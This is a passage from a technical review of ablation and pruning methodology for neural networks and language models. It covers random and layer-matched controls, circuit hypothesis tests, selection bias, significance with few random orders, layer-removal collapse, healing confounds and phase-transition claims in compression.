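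The patching order was bound to do well because it selects heads for their effect on the answer, although the experimenters computed it on open-ended questions and tested it on multiple-choice ones. The result for brain signals is more informative. Averaged over the first 30% of heads, removing the most brain-like heads did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models. But the loss beyond random removal peaked at less than a third of the patching order's peak, and only after almost twice as many heads had been removed.

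Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random ones, leaving accuracy 14 points higher with 30% of heads gone. The model may still use novelty heads, however. A random order removes important heads at a steady rate on average, so any order that removes them late will look better than random. The novelty order probably removes repetition heads late, because the two template scores have a strong negative correlation across heads (−0.83).

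To check whether novelty heads mattered elsewhere, the experimenters removed them from Llama-3.1-70B and tested it on eight other tasks. This did less damage than the median random removal order on seven tasks, and the damage on the eighth was within the random range. On every task, removing the heads with the largest estimated effect on that task hurt performance badly. This positive control shows that the tests could have revealed an important set of heads.

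The random orders matched the number of heads removed but not their layers. A follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B suggests that layers matter a good deal. Removing 130 strong repetition heads, all in layers 16 to 35, lowered the score by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from the same or nearby layers lowered it by 15. This is the reverse of what the main experiment would suggest, where removing the 800 top-ranked novelty heads from the same model lowered the score by only 8 points.

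The follow-up also removed heads from these layers that fitted neither template, and removing 25 of them did roughly as much damage as removing the 130 repetition heads. Removing a layer-matched control set might therefore have done more damage than removing the repetition heads, even though unmatched random removal did less. A difference in layers could explain gaps of 11 to 13 points, but the 42.6-point gap for the patching order is harder to explain that way.

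### When the group is too large to have a control

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used both random and layer-matched controls on groups of very different sizes. Wang calculated from the weights alone how well each head's output lines up with what each later head reads, and grouped the most strongly connected heads. Wang then ablated one group by replacing its heads' outputs with their means. This group had the most induction heads, which copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt.

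The test prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy has a much lower loss on the second block than on the first. The table gives the percentage of this difference that each ablation eliminated. The figures for the controls are medians over five random sets.

| Model | Heads in the group | Group | Control from the same layers | Control from outside the group, any layer |
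|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 (21% of all heads) | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 (12%) | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 (26%) | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo | 32 (22%) | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 (17%) | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 (43%) | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

(A figure above 100 means that the damaged model predicted the copy worse than the original block.)

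In the two smaller GPT-2 models, removing the control heads had almost no effect on copying, so the copying depended on the particular groups of heads chosen. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads reduced copying nearly as much as removing the chosen ones, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In Pythia-160m, removing control heads from the same layers as the chosen group reduced copying by 27.4%, four times as much as removing heads from anywhere outside the group, so controls need to be matched by layer.

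The two controls for Pythia-2.8B seem to contradict each other. In 17 of the model's layers, the group contains more than half the heads, so a layer-matched control has to reuse some of them. If the group contains g of a layer's H heads, the control must reuse at least 2g − H, which is 16 when the group contains 24 of 32. In total, 222 of the control's 443 heads belonged to the tested group. The control may have been destructive because of those shared heads or because of the layers it damaged. The control from outside the group avoids the overlap but draws on different layers, so its result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

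Removing the shared and unshared halves of the control separately would test whether the overlap explains the result. The overlap would explain it if removing the 222 shared heads alone caused most of the damage and removing the other 221 caused little. Half the group would then be enough to stop the copying, so the full group of 443 would be far from minimal.

The same problem arises late in every ablation curve. After k of N components have been removed, the ranked and random sets share about k²/N components, which is k/N of each set. The overlap is therefore about a tenth of each set at 10% removed and half at 50%. This makes the comparison with random orders most informative early in the curve, and it can hardly tie a collapse to particular components once half the model has been removed.

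With smaller groups, good controls can support more detailed claims. In GPT-2 small, the group of 30 consisted of five induction heads, one head that attends to the previous token, and 24 others. Ablating the previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9% of the copying, and ablating the 24 others destroyed 13.5%. Ablating these 25 heads together destroyed 72.9%, while ablating layer-matched sets of 25 destroyed a median of 2.8%. The copying therefore depends jointly on the previous-token head and the 24 others, in a way that neither the number of heads nor their layers can explain.

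### Testing circuits against random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned comparisons of this kind into formal tests. It treated a circuit as a set of connections between heads and MLPs, and tested six circuits from earlier work. Two were in small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. The other four were in trained models: the induction circuit, which copies repeated text; the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small; the greater-than circuit in the same model, which names a year later than a given one; and the docstring circuit, which completes the documentation of a Python function.

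The sufficiency test measures whether the circuit, kept on its own, scores closer to the full model than random circuits do. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and required evidence that the real one would beat at least 90% of all random circuits. At the 5% significance level, the real circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100. The difficulty of the test depends on the size of the random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random ones containing 90%.

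Partial necessity is the test closest to a control in progressive ablation. It checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could include the tested circuit's own connections.

Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal. Equivalence requires the isolated circuit to outscore the full model on about half of the examples. Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the damaged model's scores no longer vary with the intact model's from one example to the next. If they still do, some relevant information remains. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter. To find out how much change an irrelevant connection causes, Shi and colleagues add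 a random path to the circuit and then cut one of the added connections. Cutting a real connection should cause a larger change than most of these cuts do.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Induction | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-than | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Docstring | Fails | Fails | Reported both ways |

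Shi and colleagues list the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results but not in their detailed results, where fewer than half of its connections can be distinguished from irrelevant ones. They could remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit and about 20% from the IOI circuit without making either less faithful to the model.

A circuit passes the independence test when the test doesn't detect a relationship, so a small sample makes passing easier. The induction test used 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real relationship. Their results also show that damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit, because for IOI and greater-than, replacing everything in the model with values from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros.

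After an ablation curve collapses, the independence test could detect whether the log-probabilities still follow those of the intact model from prompt to prompt, even if accuracy is at chance. The minimality test suggests that, when components are then restored one at a time, a component should belong to the critical set only if restoring it helps more than restoring one known to be irrelevant.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

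None of the random controls so far corrects for selection bias. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, none of which matters, and the measured effects vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The five largest effects will add up to about 21 points, while the effects of five random heads will add up to about zero on average. On the prompts used for the ranking, the chosen heads will therefore appear to matter much more than the random ones, even if the random heads are matched by layer or output size.

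Li and colleagues compared ablating selected attention heads in the language model Pythia-410M with ablating random sets of heads from the same layers. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and asked the model to choose between two words. More Bs shifted its preference towards one of the words. To find the heads responsible for the shift, they ranked all 384, shortlisted 192, tested those one at a time to narrow them to 48, and then greedily selected up to 12. Ablating the selected heads removed 65.5 to 91.6% of the shift, depending on how the symbols were ordered, while ablating the random sets removed 2 to 7%.

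The shuffled version of the search paired each prompt containing 150 Bs with one containing 50 and swapped the two labels in each pair with probability one half. It then repeated every stage of the search and scored the result on prompts with labels swapped in the same way. The real search scored 2.69, and none of 99 shuffled searches reached that score, so the p-value is (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. The test was possible for only one of the four symbol orderings, because in the other three a given number of Bs always produces the same prompt, which leaves only one distinct pair to swap.

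The test is easier to pass than it looks, because a search can't score higher than the average difference between the two labelled groups of prompts. If 96 pairs each differ by about 3, randomly swapping the labels within pairs leaves an average difference of about 0.3, so a search on shuffled labels could not come near 2.69. The result shows that the number of Bs affects the answer and that the search found heads involved in that effect, but not that other heads would have had a smaller effect.

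For an ablation curve, it would be more useful to select heads using shuffled labels and then measure how much ablating them reduces performance on the real task. Li and colleagues include a comparison like this, but only as a diagnostic. For a ranking meant to find mathematics heads, the experimenter would shuffle which prompts count as mathematics, repeat the ranking, and ablate the top heads on real mathematics problems. If this reduces performance as much as ablating the original heads, the ranking finds heads that are influential in general.

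### New prompts, other tasks and retrained models

Measuring the drop on held-out prompts, as the first section recommended, is also the easiest protection against selection bias. In the example with 1,024 useless heads, the apparent 21-point drop would shrink to about zero. The held-out prompts have to differ from the ones used for selection. Li and colleagues used separate batches for selection and evaluation, but in the three fixed orderings both batches contained the same prompts. Their tests with other numbers of Bs, such as 25 against 175, are better evidence. In those tests, the same heads still removed 61 to 84% of the shift on average, without any new selection.

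If an ability depends on certain heads, ablating them should also hurt performance on related tasks, but not on unrelated ones. For a related task, Li and colleagues gave the model sixteen short reports, some saying for instance that an item was open and others that it was closed, and asked which state had more support. Ablating eight heads chosen only on the symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 15.2 for eight heads chosen on the reports and 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Some of the dependence therefore carries over. But both tasks required a yes or no answer, so the heads may help to produce that answer instead of weighing the evidence.

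The components of separately trained networks don't correspond, so a ranking from one network can't be reused when repeating the experiment with other training seeds. The fifth head of layer 7 may copy text in one network and do something else in another. The experimenter has to rank the components again in each network, then compare the loss beyond random and the size of the critical set. The five seeds that Li and colleagues report for their main experiment are repeated runs on a single trained model, so they don't test whether the result holds after retraining. Fine-tuned versions of one model are also weak evidence, since they start from the same weights and their components usually keep their roles. The 17-model study comes closer to real replication because it computed new scores for every model.

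### How many random orders are enough

As in the previous section, the p-value is one plus the number of random orders that do at least as much damage as the ranked order, divided by one plus the number tried. Even if the ranked order destroys the model and the random ones do nothing, the smallest possible one-sided value is 1/6, or about 0.17, with five random orders and 1/11, or about 0.09, with ten. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random orders, and 0.01 takes 99. Measuring each order at more points doesn't lower this minimum, because the removals are cumulative and each order still counts as one trial. The experimenter should also decide in advance which number to compare, such as the average loss over the first 30% of removals.

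Five random orders are enough for a rough estimate of average random damage. If the damage from random orders follows a normal distribution, five can also support a significance test, and the ranked order must lie about 2.3 standard deviations beyond their mean to be significant at the 5% level. But the distribution often has a long tail, because most random sets miss the components that matter and a few include them. In Wang's controls for the 24 other heads in GPT-2 small, for example, the median control destroyed 5.6% of the copying, but one of the five destroyed 36.1%, well above the 13.5% for the tested heads.

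A few orders can easily miss such cases. If one random set in ten causes a collapse, five draws will find no collapse 59% of the time, and ten draws will find none 35% of the time. It takes 29 draws to bring that chance below 5%.

Agreement between models can partly make up for testing only a few random orders per model. Removing components in the patching order did more damage than the random average in all 17 models. If the models' results were independent and either outcome were equally likely, this would happen by chance about once in 131,000 tries. But most of the models belong to the Llama or Qwen families, so they don't count as 17 independent tests.

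### Correcting for the rankings that failed

An experimenter who tries several rankings and reports the most damaging one needs a stricter standard. If five rankings are no better than random and the control is five random orders, the most damaging ranking will still do more damage than every random order half the time, so that result is little evidence for the ranking.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Shi and colleagues used it in their minimality test, where each connection in a circuit is a separate test. For five rankings at the 5% level, each p-value has to be 0.01 or less, which requires at least 99 random orders. Holm's method is less strict after the first step. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. Li and colleagues applied it to their shuffled-label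 test, but it changed nothing because there was only one p-value.

The correction has to cover every ranking the experimenter tried, including unreported ones. If they also varied the replacement value or the set of prompts before choosing which curve to show, each combination counts as another attempt. They can avoid most of this correction by fixing the ranking on one set of prompts, then running it once on another set and comparing it with enough matched random orders.

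## Removing layers and weights until a model fails

Researchers have traced the threshold for failure furthest into a model's internals by removing whole layers, which lets them examine the remaining layers as the model approaches collapse. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. They conclude that accuracy collapses once removal reaches the layers before the point where the right answer ranks first.

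### Where the right answer takes the lead

The study uses multiple-choice questions. To see which option is ahead partway through the model, the experimenters take the residual stream after some layer and apply the final steps that normally follow the last layer. This gives a score, called a logit, for each option. The decision margin at layer l is the correct option's logit minus that of its best rival, averaged over N questions:

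$$\text{DM}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z_{i,c} - \max_{j \neq c} z_{i,j}\Big)$$

Here z_{i,c} is the logit of the correct option on question i, and the maximum runs over the wrong options.

In the intact models, the margin is negative in the early layers and then turns positive within a short stretch of layers. This happens at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi, Liu and colleagues call the layers before this point the Silent Phase and the layers after it the Decisive Phase. In roughly the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, the same option leads regardless of the question. Over the next five layers, which option leads varies more between questions, and then the correct option moves ahead.

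The margin is an average, so its sign is weak evidence of how many answers are right. For example, a model with margins of +1, +1 and −4 on three questions gets two right, but its average margin is −0.67.

### Which layers went, and when

At each step, the experimenters measured how much each remaining layer changed the direction of the residual stream and removed the layer that changed it least. If a removal lowered accuracy by more than a set limit, they went back to the intact model, chose again which layers to remove, keeping the number the same, and continued from there.

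In Llama3-8B, the first seven removals took out layers 18 to 24. The procedure restarted in this way at the eighth, restoring layers 18, 19 and 20 and removing 25 to 28 instead. The curve is therefore not strictly cumulative, and the reported collapse is the latest one this search could find. The model would probably have failed sooner if the procedure had kept to the original order.

| Model | Margin turns positive | Late layers removed first | First removal of an earlier layer | Example shown as collapsed |
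|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Layer 18 | 18 to 28 | 12th removal (layer 17) | 12 removed (37.5%) |
| Llama2-7B | Layer 19 | 19 to 29 | 12th removal (layer 14) | 12 removed (37.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 30 | 30 to 32 | 4th removal (layer 2) | 11 removed (30.6%) |

The two Llama models fit the explanation well. Both stay accurate through the removal of eleven late layers, and both have collapsed by the time the first early layer is gone. Qwen3-4B doesn't fit, because its fourth removal is layer 2, deep in the Silent Phase, yet Shi, Liu and colleagues present the model without those four layers as an example of one that has not collapsed. It collapses somewhere between the fourth and eleventh removals, and eight of the first eleven layers removed are early ones.

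In the collapsed models, the margin stays negative through the last layer, and one option dominates the answers. This partly restates the collapse, since the margin at the last layer measures almost the same thing as accuracy. A stronger test of the theory is its prediction that the transition layer of the *intact* model determines how many layers the model can lose, which could have turned out false.

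With half the layers of Llama3-8B removed, the last remaining layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, most resembled those of layer 24 in the intact model. At the position where the model gives its answer, they most resembled those of layer 9. The model seems to retain much of its processing of the question but lose the step that turns it into a choice.

### Early layers, or too few layers?

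The greedy order removes late layers first, so the model is already badly damaged by the time it loses an early layer. In both Llama models, the twelfth removal is the first to take an early layer, but it also leaves the model with only 20 layers. Either fact could explain the collapse. An experimenter could test which one does by taking Llama3-8B with all twelve layers removed and restoring a late layer, such as 24, while leaving layer 17 out. If accuracy recovered, the model had needed more layers, rather than layer 17 in particular.

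Shi, Liu and colleagues ran a different test, removing one or two layers near the transition from an otherwise intact Llama3-8B:

| Layers removed | ARC-Challenge accuracy (%) | Average over seven tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 82.8 | 74.8 |
| 17 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| 18 | 81.7 | 73.7 |
| 19 | 82.7 | 75.9 |
| 16 and 17 | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| 17 and 18 | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| 18 and 19 | 65.7 | 66.6 |

ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, most with four options. Removing layers 17 and 18 together does the most damage, and Shi, Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of a bottleneck at the transition. However, layer 16 is also in the Silent Phase, and removing it does about as little damage as removing layer 19, so the phase as a whole can't be as fragile as the theory implies.

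On ARC-Challenge, removing layers 17 and 18 does 10.7 points more damage than removing layers 18 and 19. Layer 17 accounts for nearly all of this difference, since removing it alone does 10.4 points more damage than removing layer 19 alone. The two pairs therefore show about the same degree of joint dependence. The results support the claim that layer 17 matters more than its neighbours, but they can't show that the transition region is unusually sensitive, because they don't include pairs from other parts of the model.

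The damage is also mostly limited to certain tests. Compared with removing layer 19 alone, removing 17 and 18 lowers accuracy by 23 to 34 points on the four tests that mostly offer four options, but by no more than 3 points on the three that offer two. These layers may therefore help the model choose among several options rather than make decisions in general. Even with both removed, the model answers 55% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, about twice the rate of guessing, although its average margin on that test is negative.

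In another experiment, Shi, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the residual stream, scaled to the normal spread of each layer's activations. Weak noise in the Silent Phase reduced the margin considerably, while the Decisive Phase tolerated stronger noise. This would be expected even if the phases didn't exist, because noise added early passes through more layers, each of which may amplify it. If the theory is right, sensitivity should fall abruptly at the transition layer, whereas an effect of depth alone should decline gradually. Adding noise at one layer at a time would test this.

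### Three models behind a correlation

The evidence that looks strongest is a correlation of −0.96 (p < 0.001) between the transition layer and the fraction of layers a model can lose before it collapses, calculated across all pairs of a model and a test. A correlation this strong would be significant at that level with eight or nine independent pairs.

But the pairs come from only three models, and tests of the same model aren't independent because they share all its weights. If we count each model once, a correlation of −0.96 has a p-value of about 0.18. Even three may overstate the number of independent data points, because the two Llama models have the same number of layers and nearly the same transition layer. The correlation therefore comes mostly from the difference between them and Qwen3-4B, which also differs in size, depth and training, and a line through two clusters always fits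 well. A fair test would use a dozen models from different families, with transition layers spread over the whole range.

### A small change that later layers amplify

The greedy order also relies on the assumption that a layer matters little if it barely changes the direction of the stream. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that this can be completely wrong. In a version of their construction with numbers filled in, the stream has three coordinates and starts at (0, 1, 0), and the model answers "yes" if the first coordinate ends up larger than the second.

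1. Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate, giving (0, 1, 100).
2. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate, giving (1, 1, 100).
3. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 100 from the third, giving (101, 1, 0).

Layer 2 hardly turns the vector. The cosine between its input and output is 0.99995, so a greedy search would remove this layer first. Without it, the stream ends at (0, 1, 0), and the answer changes to "no".

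Similarly, layer 16 of the trained language model OLMo changes the stream very little, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets and reduced the model to guessing on ARC-Challenge. Over the middle layers of three models, the size of a layer's change to the stream correlated moderately with the damage from removing it in Pythia (an absolute correlation of 0.46) and weakly in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15). A sudden collapse in a greedy run may therefore come from removing a single indispensable layer that had been ranked as dispensable.

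Hinostroza and colleagues instead remove the layer whose loss lowers accuracy least, then retest all the remaining layers before removing the next. Llama-3-8B kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, after losing 22% of its layers in this order. Gromov and colleagues saw accuracy on the same test fall as soon as they removed any layers, so part of that early decline came from their choice of layers. However, Hinostroza and colleagues chose their order using training questions from HellaSwag, which gives it an advantage. Layers that matter for one task may hardly matter for another. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions and about 1% on programming instructions.

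### What a healed model can relearn

Many layer-removal studies retrain the model (called "healing") before testing it. The performance curve then shows what the remaining components can learn to do. If the original model relied on a layer whose work these components can easily take over, the curve stays flat and doesn't show that dependence.

Hinostroza and colleagues measured how far healing hides the choice of layers. They removed layers in three ways and fine-tuned each damaged model for up to ten passes through the data. On their scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score:

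| Layers removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by similarity | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | Described as competitive |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

After healing, it hardly mattered which quarter of the layers had been removed. Before healing, choosing layers by accuracy instead of similarity had raised scores by about 8 percentage points on average in Llama-3-8B. So a healed curve that stays flat up to 25% is almost no evidence of which layers the original model used. At 50% the choice mattered a great deal, and at 75% little was left to compare. Hinostroza and colleagues used the test questions themselves to pick the best of the ten passes, so all the reported scores are somewhat too high, but this probably doesn't explain the large gaps at 50%.

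The fine-tuned scores in the decision-transition study show the confound even more clearly. After losing ten of its 32 layers and being fine-tuned, Llama3-8B scored 94.6% on HellaSwag and 88.2% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. With only layer 19 missing and no fine-tuning, it had scored 71.9% and 58.1%. Removing nine more layers can't have made the model better at these tests, so the fine-tuning must have taught it a good deal. For one competing method, which removes the selected layers all at once, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 31% to 60% as the share of missing layers went from 12.5% to 31.2%. An experimenter can measure this effect by giving the intact model the same fine-tuning and plotting its score beside the curve for the fine-tuned, pruned models.

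Shi, Liu and colleagues also looked for the point where fine-tuning stops helping. Fine-tuning partly restored the transition to a positive margin when 12 layers were missing from Llama3-8B. It also improved the margin when 13 or 14 were missing, but the margin stayed negative. They conclude that fine-tuning can't rebuild the structure destroyed by removing layers.

Three passes through the training data are too few to support that conclusion. In the healing experiment of Hinostroza and colleagues, models that had lost half their layers still scored well above chance, even when the layers were chosen at random. The two studies differ in their tests, training and choice of layers, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the 13-layer limit is specific to one removal order and one training recipe, and may not be a minimum depth for the task.

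### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Papers on pruning often describe a collapse as a phase transition, but in physics the term is more specific than "sudden change". As Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) explain in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, an experimenter usually varies a control variable, such as temperature, and measures an order parameter, such as how strongly a piece of iron is magnetised. Near some transitions, the order parameter follows a power law. Krakauer et al. doubt that jumps in the abilities of language models qualify as phase transitions, partly because it is unclear what the phases would be.

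In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a second-order transition it falls continuously to zero, though it may fall very steeply near the end. Iron loses its magnetisation this way as it heats up. If m is the order parameter, p the control variable and p_c its critical value, then just above p_c

$$m \propto (p - p_c)^{\mu}$$

With μ = ½ and distances of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.01 from the critical point, m is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in suitable units. The curve becomes vertical at p_c but stays continuous. With fine enough steps, no single removal would account for much of the fall, so a second-order transition is not a sharp drop in the sense used here.

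Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, claim to have found second-order behaviour in small image classifiers. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional network on two sets of handwritten characters, MNIST (digits) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). They deleted the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps, retraining after each. Each step removed 0.02% of the original connections, so even the last 1% spans 50 measurements, a much finer resolution than in most ablation curves.

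Accuracy changed little until about 98% of the connections were gone. In the fully connected network, it collapsed when less than 1% of the connections remained on MNIST and when about 1.2% remained on KMNIST. Pesce and colleagues fitted the power law to accuracy and to prediction entropy, which is high when a network uses all ten classes equally and zero when it puts every image in the same class. They report that the exponents are "qualitatively consistent" and suggest that the networks share one kind of critical behaviour. In one of the four combinations of network and dataset, the data fluctuated too much for a reliable estimate.

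The fits alone are weak evidence, because a power law whose critical point is also fitted can match many steep curves over a short range. The law as written also makes accuracy fall to zero at p_c, but a network guessing among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time. The amount by which accuracy exceeds 10% would be a more natural order parameter.

Varying the size of the network would be a better test. In any finite system the order parameter changes smoothly, and a true transition exists only in the limit of infinite size. Physicists therefore check whether the curves sharpen in a regular way as the size N grows:

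$$m(p, N) = N^{-a}\,F\big((p - p_c)\,N^{b}\big)$$

The function F and the positive constants a and b must be the same for every size. If b is ½, for example, a network four times as large should have a drop half as wide, and the rescaled curves should lie on top of each other. If the drop covers the same fraction of connections at every size, it is only a steep decline. An experimenter could test this by training the fully connected network at five or six widths. Pesce and colleagues compared two architectures rather than a series of sizes, so their results don't show whether the drop narrows as the network grows.

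Retraining matters here too. Pesce and colleagues report that performance declines quickly without it, which obscures the critical behaviour. The threshold near 1% therefore measures how few connections the model needs to still be able to learn the task.

If the transition is real, it is evidence against attributing the collapse to particular components. In percolation, the physics model that Pesce and colleagues use, a large network falls apart once too few links remain, and no specific link is responsible. One of their experiments also supports this. They randomly rewired a pruned network, keeping the number of connections at each neuron, and trained it from the original starting weights. It still learned, though less well than the full network, while equally small networks with randomly chosen connections could not be trained. The number of connections at each neuron seems to matter more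 than which neurons they join. The collapse of Llama-3.2-1B after losing four neurons is different because it depends on a few identified components and happens in a single step.

### Collapse ranges across compression methods

For large language models, the broadest claim comes from Ma, Li and colleagues, who published *Phase transitions in large language model compression* in 2026. As Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an updated survey, describe it, Ma and colleagues tested about 40 compression methods on models from the LLaMA-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They found that performance declines gently up to a critical point and then collapses. Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, summarises the same paper with slightly different figures:

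| Method | What it does | Where performance collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured pruning | Deletes individual weights | 55–65% deleted |
| Structured pruning | Deletes whole units | 30–45% deleted |
| Quantization | Stores every weight with fewer bits | Below 3 bits (Berti and colleagues) or at 3 bits (Gupta) |
| Low-rank decomposition | Replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones | 20–30% reduction (Berti and colleagues) or 16–40% (Gupta) |

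Only the two kinds of pruning are ablations. Quantization changes every weight a little and removes none, so its threshold can't identify a component. The pruning ranges are a useful warning that removing 40% of a model's units usually makes it collapse, whichever units the experimenter chooses. But a range of 30–45% describes how thresholds vary between models and methods, not how sharp any one threshold is. The range isn't universal either, since Gromov and colleagues found layer-removal thresholds from 20% to 55%.

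Larger models seem to tolerate more compression. Berti and colleagues report that, with 2-bit weights, a 70-billion-parameter model kept about 90% of its MMLU accuracy, while models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost about a quarter of theirs. This comparison concerns only where the collapse occurs. The physicist's test is whether, as models get larger, the drop also gets narrower and its location approaches a fixed critical point.

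Ma and colleagues explain the thresholds by proposing that each type of method draws on its own reserve of redundancy, and that the methods' errors simply add up when they are combined. *Phase transitions in large language model compression* treats these reserves as independent, so using up one should barely change the thresholds of the others. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) disputes this for low-rank decomposition and quantization. It gives a mathematical proof that the two interact and reports experiments in which combining them significantly reduced performance.

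Gupta tries to extend the explanation to single components. He theorizes that heads and MLPs that represent many different features have less redundancy, and so reach their own collapse points earlier. In GPT-2 Medium, his measure of this was almost unrelated to a standard pruning score (a rank correlation of −0.05 over 384 heads), so it captures something that score doesn't. But using it to decide how much to prune each component didn't improve perplexity, and the predicted collapse points of individual components haven't been tested.

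*Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a collapse is concentrated in particular layers. Performance dropped sharply under several pruning strategies in two image classifiers, one of them a transformer that failed at about 60% sparsity. In each network, a few layers differed greatly before and after the collapse, while the others stayed stable. The paper concludes that a small number of critical components are mainly responsible for the failure.

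The two versions of the other network, VGG16, were far apart, however, with 94.24% and 99.53% of the weights removed. The second has only about a twelfth as many weights left as the first, so the changes in those few layers may not have happened at the cliff. They could also be a result of the failure rather than its cause. An experimenter could test this by restoring the deleted weights in just those layers of the collapsed network, then comparing the recovery with that from restoring the same number of weights elsewhere, without retraining in either case.
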